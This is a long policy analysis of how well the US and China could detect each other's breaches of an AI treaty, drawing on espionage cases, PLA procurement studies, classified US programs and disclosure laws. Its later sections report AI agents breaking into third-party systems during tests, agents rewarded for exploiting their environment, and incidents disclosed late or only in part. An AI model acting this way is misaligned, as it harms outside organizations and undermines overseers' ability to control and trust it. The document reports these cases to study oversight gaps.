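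The White House memo on Alibaba included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. The public learned little from the declassification. The Financial Times, which broke the story, could not verify the claims and did not publish the full text, as *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims* noted. The memo gave no details of the supposed targets (Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025)). The White House alleged that Alibaba gave the military customers' payment records and AI services. Alibaba called this "complete nonsense", according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025).

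Moolenaar's claim has the firmest basis because his committee obtained documents from Nvidia (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). But the documents concern Nvidia's technical help in 2024, so the military part of the claim needs separate evidence. According to Reuters, Moolenaar wrote that there was no public sign of military use at that time.

The claim about Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, is the most useful for thinking about a treaty because it concerns a particular model and place. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia but would not explain how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).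 That may well be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because outsiders who find no traces can't tell whether DeepSeek removed them or the accusation was false.

Two months earlier, The Information had reported much the same story, citing unnamed sources. It said that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centers abroad, let inspectors see them, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)). The official's statement may be independent confirmation, or the reporters and the government may have heard it from the same people. The public can't tell which, so the two reports together are weaker evidence than two reports known to be independent. McGuire treated the matter as settled and used it to argue against exporting any AI chips to China.

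### What Beijing collects

Chinese collection against American AI has a longer public record because American victims and prosecutors talk about it. Lohn testified in April 2026 that, besides hacking, Chinese organizations buy data from brokers, copy traffic that passes through their telecoms networks, and recruit people who know how to build things. He described American AI developers as newcomers with little experience of serious espionage, whose business often depends on giving huge numbers of people access.

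Lohn does not think China wants everything American AI companies have. He says those companies are racing to build the most capable system, while Chinese developers aim for wide use and can do well with cheaper models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services at home and has discouraged purchases of American chips. But he thinks the motive for theft is growing because the best models now help hackers. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which China could not try, so to learn what it can do "they have to steal it." Beijing could also learn something from published test results. An AI developer that has found thousands of unrepaired software flaws is also a tempting target just for its list of them.

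The most detailed public case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he negotiated with one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge to make it look like he was in the office. They charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload.

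In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, which the FBI called the first conviction of its kind involving AI (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026)). In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The ruling covered his state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023 (quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*), before he applied to a Chinese government talent program later in 2023.

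Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and he is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies anyway. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

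Ding's files would help someone build a supercomputer, but Beijing could not learn from them whether Google was complying with a treaty. Other operations are closer to what a treaty monitor needs. In January 2025 the State Department blamed a Chinese campaign called Salt Typhoon for break-ins at American telephone and internet companies, and linked a hacker affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security to an attack on the Treasury's network (Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*). Such access could reveal what American officials say to each other about an agreement.

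Spies may not need to hack. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point to buildings where several companies, sometimes both Chinese and American, rent space for their servers side by side. A tenant or contractor with regular access could plant a device or swap a component. Shah and Feldman estimate that such shared sites provide about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They write about Chinese spies, but an American agency could do the same to a Chinese tenant in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

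### Does spying widen the gap?

If Beijing learns about American AI from spies as well as newspapers, the difference in what the two governments know could be larger than public sources suggest. But American agencies spy too, and they have more left to find out. Let *d* be the chance that public sources expose a violation, and let *s* be the chance that spies find one that public sources miss. The total chance of detection is

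**1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)**

The table uses the critics' figures from earlier, 0.8 for American violations and 0.3 for Chinese ones. The values of *s* are invented.

| Value of *s* | China detects an American violation | United States detects a Chinese violation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spying | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for China, 0.1 for the United States | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

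If *s* were 0.5 for both countries, spying would halve the gap. If it were 0.5 for China, the gap would widen only if the American figure were below about 0.14. A figure that low might have been realistic just after the CIA lost its network. Whether it is realistic today depends on how far the CIA has rebuilt the network, and perhaps more on cyber access, about which officials disclose very little.

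### Knowing without being able to show it

Suppose the NSA copies a training log that proves a Chinese company broke a treaty. If the United States publishes the log, the company's engineers can work out which machine it came from and shut off the NSA's access. If it publishes only its conclusion, China will deny the charge, and other countries will have to decide whom to believe, with many remembering that the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were false.

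Proving who was responsible is a separate problem. American prosecutors had Ding's files, his documents and 11 days of trial, and a judge still found the link to the Chinese government unproven. A treaty need not require as much proof as a criminal court does. If it held governments responsible for what their companies do, Beijing would have to dispute what a company did instead of its own link to the company.

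A government may also know about a breach and prefer to say nothing. Shah and Feldman report that the Commerce Department drafted a restriction on Chinese equipment in American data centers, and that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing. A president who had just signed an agreement with Xi would have similar reasons to overlook an ambiguous report.

Deterrence weakens when a country stays silent about violations it has detected. The threshold in the earlier example was a 50% chance of detection. If the United States detects 65% of Chinese violations but acts on only 70% of those, China faces consequences in about 46% of cases. That is below the threshold, so cheating becomes worthwhile again.

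Secret evidence is more useful between governments than in public. American officials could confront Beijing privately, and if China's leaders had ordered the breach, they would know the charge was true. If a company had acted on its own, Beijing would need enough detail to investigate, which the Americans might not want to share. A treaty with inspections offers a way around this, because inspectors could use intelligence to decide where to look, and both governments could then argue over the findings without discussing the secret source.

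### Better security and less to see

At a House hearing in July 2026, former officials said that American counterintelligence had not kept up with the threat to AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated program. Lohn wants mandatory security standards and thinks Congress should support AI companies only if they meet them. Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers in general would do harm. Some witnesses at another House hearing, in June, cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026), and Lohn says that American policies that repel foreign talent have already helped China recruit it.

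Laboratories have reason to improve their security with or without a treaty, but the same measures would make violations of one harder to detect. If laboratories in both countries improved enough to cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.2, China's chance of detecting an American violation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.84, because it could still rely on newspaper reports. The American chance of detecting a Chinese violation would fall from 0.65 to 0.44. Chinese companies have strong reason to make those improvements now that the CIA has publicly named them as targets.

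Tighter security could also reduce what newspapers learn. An American laboratory that lets employees see only the parts of a project they work on is less vulnerable to another Linwei Ding, but fewer of its employees could notice a forbidden training run and report it.

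## Public evidence on Chinese military AI

The Chinese military is the hardest case for the view that outsiders can see enough of Chinese AI development. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has no shareholders, and China's filing rules for AI services don't cover its research. But it publishes thousands of notices describing what it needs, because it wants to buy AI from ordinary companies as well as from state arms makers.

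### Where analysts look

Analysts combine several kinds of public material, each with its own weakness.

| Source | What analysts can learn | Why it may mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for bids | What the military wants, sometimes in technical detail | Nobody may ever supply it |
| Award notices | Who won, and often the price | The title may be vague and the product may fail |
| Patents | Which methods an institute has worked on | Inventors patent things that nobody builds |
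| Research papers | Results, and who works with whom | A method may work only in simulation |
| Job advertisements | Where employers want AI skills | Employers may not fill the jobs |
| Company records and websites | Owners, age, size and advertised products | Companies exaggerate, and some owners hide |
| State media | Equipment on display | The military chooses what to show |

Combining sources can also mislead. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them. State media have separately shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills. Someone who merged the two reports would conclude that China has armed robot dogs that hunt targets in packs, which neither report supports.

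### Who won 2,857 contracts

The largest public study of the PLA's AI suppliers is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024.

They first searched military procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "human in the loop". They then checked the project titles against a second list of words, and separately had an OpenAI model judge whether each notice met a written definition of "AI-related". They accepted the result if the two checks agreed and had a person decide if they didn't.

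The second list includes broad words such as "data", "server" and "simulation". The definition is also broad, covering any notice that "may involve" AI, as well as the collection and processing of data. Some of the 2,857 contracts are therefore probably for ordinary computing, and checking whether the two tests agree would not reveal which ones.

In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

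| Type of winner | Organizations | Known value of contracts | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Other companies | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and CETC, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. Companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned won 764 in total, more than either of the other groups. McFaul and colleagues expect many of these companies to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

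The notices revealed suppliers that other researchers had missed. An Australian think tank rates the risk of partnering with Chinese universities based on their defense links. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it had rated 14 as medium or low risk and left eight off its list. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts.

But the study covers only a small part of what the PLA buys, and it leaves out everything classified. The public notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 per contract. The total is about 7% of what Alibaba invested in a single recent quarter. This money is mostly for adapting AI to particular jobs, not for training a frontier model. A company that does well in a public contract may also get follow-on work through invitation-only tenders, so the public record may end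 just as a project becomes important.

The trend is also hard to interpret. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16% increase, though their counts give 20%. The count would have risen by the same amount if the PLA had bought no more than before but published 12% of its contracts instead of 10%.

### What the military asks for

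A later study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), analyzed more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes. Others were for algorithms to recognize submarines from sonar data or to spot a satellite leaving its usual orbit.

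Probasco and colleagues found some of the PLA's requests "surprisingly transparent". They attribute this to the PLA's wish to reach companies that have never worked for it, which it can do only by publicizing what it needs. If they are right, the openness is a side effect of buying from civilian companies. The PLA could give a secret project to CETC without advertising it.

Most of the projects in the requests have small budgets, many have deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes the researchers' view that Beijing is experimenting with whatever is available and expects small gains to add up.

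Many requests are for decision-support software, which helps commanders assess a situation or find targets. These requests bear on the promise from Shenzhen that humans will take part in military decisions. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want such software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment, which would also give it a reason to rely heavily on the software. But the requests don't show how much commanders will decide for themselves.

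A request also does not show that anyone built the software, and even a contract award does not show that the system works. The share of requests that led to awards is also uncertain. The 2,857 awards equal about a third of the 9,000 requests, but one purchase can produce several documents, such as an early statement of intent and then an open tender, and some awards are missing from the data.

Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell how far the PLA has adopted what it asked for. As a hypothetical example, suppose a third of the 9,000 requests lead to a contract, half of those contracts produce something that works, and the PLA adopts a quarter of what works. About 4% of the requests, or 375, would then end in use. If the chance were three-quarters at each step, about 3,800 would.

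### DeepSeek in military documents

Probasco and colleagues found that some PLA requests name commercial models, including DeepSeek's. Their documents end in December 2024, so parts of the PLA were interested in DeepSeek before it became famous abroad.

In 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can support combat operations on its own at 50 kilometers an hour and was said to run on DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records that year and found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from organizations linked to the PLA, Taiwan News reported. Alibaba's Qwen models also appear in the records, and Chinese military institutions still use restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Reuters*.

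A dozen tenders is far fewer than the 150 mentions of DeepSeek that an American official claimed in June 2025. Both counts could be right, because the official counted mentions instead of tenders and included records of the PLA's suppliers.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a PLA unit can download a model and run it without asking the company. Neither count therefore shows that DeepSeek works with the military. Showing that would take separate evidence, such as a contract or messages between the company's engineers and the buyer.

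Commercial models give foreign analysts one advantage. If a tender asks for a published DeepSeek model, an American laboratory can test the same model and learn what it can do, but it still would not know how the military had retrained the model or what equipment it was connected to. OODA Loop's *How China Could Use DeepSeek for an Era of War* quotes the Reuters caveat that how these weapons work and how widely the PLA has deployed them are state secrets.

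### One contract, from notice to conclusion

In January 2024 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won a contract worth nearly $167,000 for "The Development of a Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". "Multimodal" means the system handles several kinds of data, such as images and speech.

| Question | What an analyst can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
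| What was the purchase? | Development work on software or equipment that helps make or carry out decisions | Whether it is for a drone, a command post or a laboratory |
| Who was the seller? | A university with close military ties, which won 33 AI-related contracts in two years | Which of its laboratories did the work |
| Who was the buyer? | Probably the PLA, or less likely a state arms company | The unit |
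| How serious is the project? | The price is typical for a research institution, so it is probably an experiment | Whether a larger, unpublished contract followed |
| Does the system work, and is it in use? | Nothing | Everything |

McFaul and colleagues do not name the buyer, which makes the request much harder to interpret. A missile brigade's request would mean something different from a military academy's.

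The phrase most relevant to a treaty, "human-machine," is ambiguous. It could mean that a person approves each decision, or that the machine takes spoken orders and then acts alone. An American official could use this notice to decide which university to watch, but not to show whether China was keeping the Shenzhen promise.

Other contract titles are deliberately vague. The same university won almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". A CETC institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million to build an information system based on "big data". The Nanjing contract is worth about three times the estimated cost of a training run just over the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Nothing suggests that the institute did such a run, but an ordinary contract with an unremarkable title could fund one.

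### Records that foreigners can no longer read

This material has become harder to access. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, stopped many foreign institutions from reading parts of its collection, including dissertations and conference papers. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect that July covers documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets, so a Chinese researcher can't be sure that sending a public tender to a foreign client is legal.

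Probasco and colleagues write that the procurement requests they studied are also no longer online. For that reason, and because the documents are sensitive, they don't cite individual requests, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the translations against the originals. They might want to, because CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the PLA's procurement documents to argue for a particular policy.

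Researchers can measure only part of the loss of public PLA procurement notices. Those who keep copies could check each year how many of the original pages still load. But some missing pages might be expired tenders that a website routinely deletes, and the check would miss notices that the PLA chose not to publish. To measure those, researchers would need to know how much the PLA buys in total.

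Military notices kept appearing for at least 18 months after the new law took effect, and the number of known documents grew. CSET based a 2021 report on nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, while the later study found 2,857 awards in two years. The studies used different methods, so the increase does not prove that the PLA became more open.

As with company records, the restrictions hurt journalists and academics more than intelligence agencies. But even an agency that copied the pages in time will miss whatever the PLA no longer publishes.

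### Reading too much into the evidence

Analysts can also overestimate China by treating a plan as a finished capability or an ordinary building as a secret program. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), shows how this can happen. Strider sells intelligence to companies and governments, and SCSP is a nonprofit that wants to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. Both have an interest in Americans taking Chinese AI seriously. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but outsiders can't check much of their evidence because it comes from Strider's private data.

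Strider and SCSP identified 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners and more than 750 exaflops of computing power, far above the government's goal of 105 exaflops for AI by 2025. However, 101 of the sites had only been announced, accounting for more than half of the computing power. Strider and SCSP also counted partly built sites as operational at their full planned capacity, so the total for working sites is too high as well. They acknowledge that many sites may take five to ten years to reach full capacity, and that they could not adjust for the precision of the calculations. The 750 exaflops is a rough measure of planned capacity, but someone who read only the summary could easily mistake it for installed capacity.

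Of the 856 organizations behind the data centers, including parent companies, 88 have some tie to the PLA, the defense industry or an organization under American restrictions. A tie can be as slight as registering as a PLA supplier. Strider and SCSP call the PLA a "central beneficiary" of the construction, a strong conclusion given that only about a tenth of the organizations have such ties. They also describe Tsinghua University as affiliated with the PLA, while McFaul and colleagues treat it as a civilian university that does some defense work.

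Screening data centers for military ties produces many false alarms when real military sites are rare. Suppose ten of the 207 data centers do important military work, and the screening flags nine of those ten and a tenth of the other 197. It would flag about 29 sites, about 20 of them false alarms.

Two of the case studies describe sites whose military role is ambiguous. A computing center in Chengdu advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, but it also serves general customers, and an advertisement doesn't prove that the PLA bought anything. The other site is a data center 30 meters under the sea off Hainan. One of its owners is under American sanctions and another is a registered PLA supplier. Its developers publicized it, it runs chatbots based on DeepSeek, and seawater is a cheap way to cool chips. It might still alarm an analyst familiar with Baker and colleagues'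 scenario of a government building a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The site could be used for military work, but so could any data center on land.

Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced AI. An analyst who expects a secret frontier project may take a guarded building as evidence of one, and give less attention to a $167,000 contract for software that could end up in a command post.

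## What the United States does not disclose

The critics' first premise, that an American violation would become public, is weakest where the American government works in secret. The Pentagon, like Chinese military institutes, sometimes buys AI under titles too vague to interpret.

### Classified work

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Its notice described the work as prototyping "frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", terms that could cover tasks ranging from choosing targets to processing travel claims. A month later Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling.

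The four contract ceilings add up to $800 million, more than the $535.5 million in priced AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues found for the whole PLA over two years. But a ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract, and it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. An outsider using these records to compare the two militaries' AI spending would be comparing American spending limits with Chinese contract prices.

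Other American records also leave out the secret part.

| Public record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract notices | Company, maximum value, broad purpose | Classified contracts, and usually the results |
| Defense budget | Money requested for each open program | Details of classified programs, which appear under code names or in lump sums |
| Intelligence budget | One total for the year | How agencies divide it |
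| Inventories of government AI | What civilian agencies use AI for | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Freedom of Information requests | Documents the law obliges an agency to release | Classified papers and trade secrets |

Commercial models also run on the military's classified networks. Security officials must first approve the system, and only people with clearances can use it. Much of what the public knows about the terms for military use of these models comes from a dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for classified networks and published parts of its contract. Outsiders would probably have learned much less if Anthropic had quietly agreed to the Pentagon's demands.

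The promise from Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions is also hard to check in the United States. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The reviews are not public, so a Chinese official can read the directive without learning whether American officers follow it.

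Some members of Congress learn about secret programs and could object to one that broke a treaty. But they are not allowed to tell the public or the Chinese government what they have learned.

### Models that stay inside

American companies also keep secrets. A developer normally uses a new model internally before customers can, partly because testing and adding safeguards takes time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, describes a stronger reason to wait. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that can do part of their work helps build a better model, which can do more of it, so the leading company can extend its lead. If it sold access to the model, its competitors would get the same help.

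In 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would use a growing number of AI systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems were in service, but acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their own models. A clear example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) said that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and the public learned of the model because of the attack.

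OpenAI voluntarily revealed another unreleased model. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts the model had written. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but cannot learn from them how much compute the model needed or what else it can do.

The government may know more than the public about such models. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were to approve the first customers one by one. American officials therefore knew about a model the public could not use, while Chinese officials had to rely on the press.

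Internal models are also hard for outsiders to describe. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and may have permission to change code or start training runs. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model every week, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. Because internal models have no release date, a treaty that required tests "before deployment" would need another way to define when an experiment becomes a working system.

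Chinese officials who rely on public tests could underestimate the American lead because American developers hold models back before release. If the public lag is eight months, and American developers hold models back for six months while Chinese developers wait two, the real lead is a year by the earlier formula.

### An 81-point range under the same law

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they tell the public about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame summarized it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

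Some of the fall may come from changes in the study. The researchers revised their questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding these three cannot explain all of the fall. xAI scored 14, and even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the other ten companies would have averaged only about 51. Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

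Companies disclosed least about their training data, the compute they used, and what happened after release. A monitor checking a compute cap would want to know how much compute they used. Meta and DeepSeek scored low on transparency even though both publish their models' weights.

IBM scored 95, while xAI, also an American company, scored 14. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. The kind of customer also seems to matter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that on questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell only to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the rest. The index measures what companies volunteer, so it is little help in judging whether a breach would come out, since a company with a high score could still leave out one forbidden project.

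### How late the news came

In 2026, AI agents from several American companies broke into other organizations' systems during training or tests. These incidents are the best available evidence of how quickly problems at American AI companies become public. The table shows how long after the start of each incident the public learned of it. Where a company gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

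| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July, after 10 days |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 24 September | At most 98 days | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, after 84 days |
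| Anthropic's models in three organizations | From April | 30 July | 91–120 days | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini in three company systems | May | 18 September | 110–140 days | Google, confirming a Bloomberg report |

The Hugging Face case became public fastest because the company noticed the attack itself. Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An open-weight Chinese model had helped it end the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

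OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's models had used. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

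For the Australian portal, 24 September is only the latest possible date. It comes from a headline in Linford's (2026) newsletter *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*.

The Anthropic and Google cases both came from security tests that the company Irregular runs for AI developers. Irregular says these breaches, and those that OpenAI and Meta disclosed from its tests, were a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding in which its models were told they were in a simulation although the test systems had live internet access. Irregular informed the developers in late July. Anthropic announced its breaches within days, and Google confirmed its own about seven weeks later, after Bloomberg had learned of them. Constantin dates the incidents to May, although Anthropic traced its earliest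 to April.

Each delay has two parts, the time a company takes to notice an accident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to notice and one to tell. In Google's case, roughly two to three months passed before Irregular's warning, and Google took another seven weeks to tell anyone. A disclosure rule can shorten only the second part, so a government that wants to warn China about an accident on the day it happens also needs companies that can recognize their own accidents.

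The proposed incident channel may not reach private companies. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who says the plan leaves them out. If OpenAI's agents entered a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could warn Beijing only after OpenAI had discovered the intrusion and reported it.

### At least 80 incidents

On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June had not stopped the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing facts, though the victim, reporters and state officials were already questioning OpenAI.

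Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) that by late September OpenAI had warned dozens of organizations about its models' behavior and published summaries that did not name those organizations. OpenAI said the review would take much more time.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the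 problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The suit offers a rare estimate of how many American incidents became public. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the 80. Focal News is a small local outlet, and the public can learn of incidents that a company does not disclose. But Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* also says that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

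If the figure is right, the share is 35%, which is much closer to the 30% chance of detection that the earlier example assumed for Chinese violations than to the 80% it assumed for American ones. If Chinese officials began with a 20% estimate that the United States was cheating, a 35% chance of detection would lower that estimate to 14% after a year without news. An 80% chance would lower it to 5%. An accident during a test isn't a treaty violation, so the 35% doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that 80% was too high.

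The count of 80 is also a minimum, since it can include only incidents that somebody noticed. National counts have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). As with the smuggling cases, this rise does not show that failures became more common.

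### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on disclosure by frontier developers that Kwon and Casper compare. Both explicitly cover internal use.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| What the public gets | A safety plan, and a report on each new model offered to others | Much the same |
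| What officials get about internal use | A confidential risk summary every quarter | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for employees who speak up | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None |

The public reports cover models that a company offers to outsiders, so a model kept inside the company appears mainly in the confidential summaries. Those summaries include the developer's conclusions but not the test data, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check the conclusions. Both laws also require developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

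California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the two months in which OpenAI did not know about the Australian break-in. Officials in both states may share incident reports with other parts of government, and California's may send them to the federal government. They don't have to publish each report, so the public can remain unaware of an incident even if the developer reports it on time.

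The laws also apply only to models trained with a lot of compute. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A company whose largest training run used ten times the treaty limit would not have to report to California.

A bill in Congress would let federal officials demand code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first need to know whom to ask, and that the bill's ban on releasing unapproved models would not affect a model that is never released. A company could use a powerful system internally for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them. European rules have a similar gap. Developers must give the EU detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for models used only internally they mostly have to provide a general description of their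 safety procedures.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot program that gives four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, access to experimental models, training data, code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. A treaty inspector could not rely on those terms, because a company hiding a forbidden training run would exclude it from the agreement.

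### Who may speak, and to whom

Employees are the most likely people to reveal a breach that has no outside victim. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster might notice an oversized training run but not belong to that group. Older laws may protect employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations to the government, but violating a treaty counts as neither until the treaty becomes domestic law.

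Kwon and Casper add that a witness has to recognize the problem, know that it matters legally, and risk their career even when the law formally protects them. New York's act contains no whistleblower protection.

Someone in a classified program has fewer options. They can lawfully report an American treaty breach to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but both must keep it secret. Officials can therefore learn of the breach and even stop it without China finding out. The CIA employees who kept the toxins had not reported them at all.

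### Two Chinese cases

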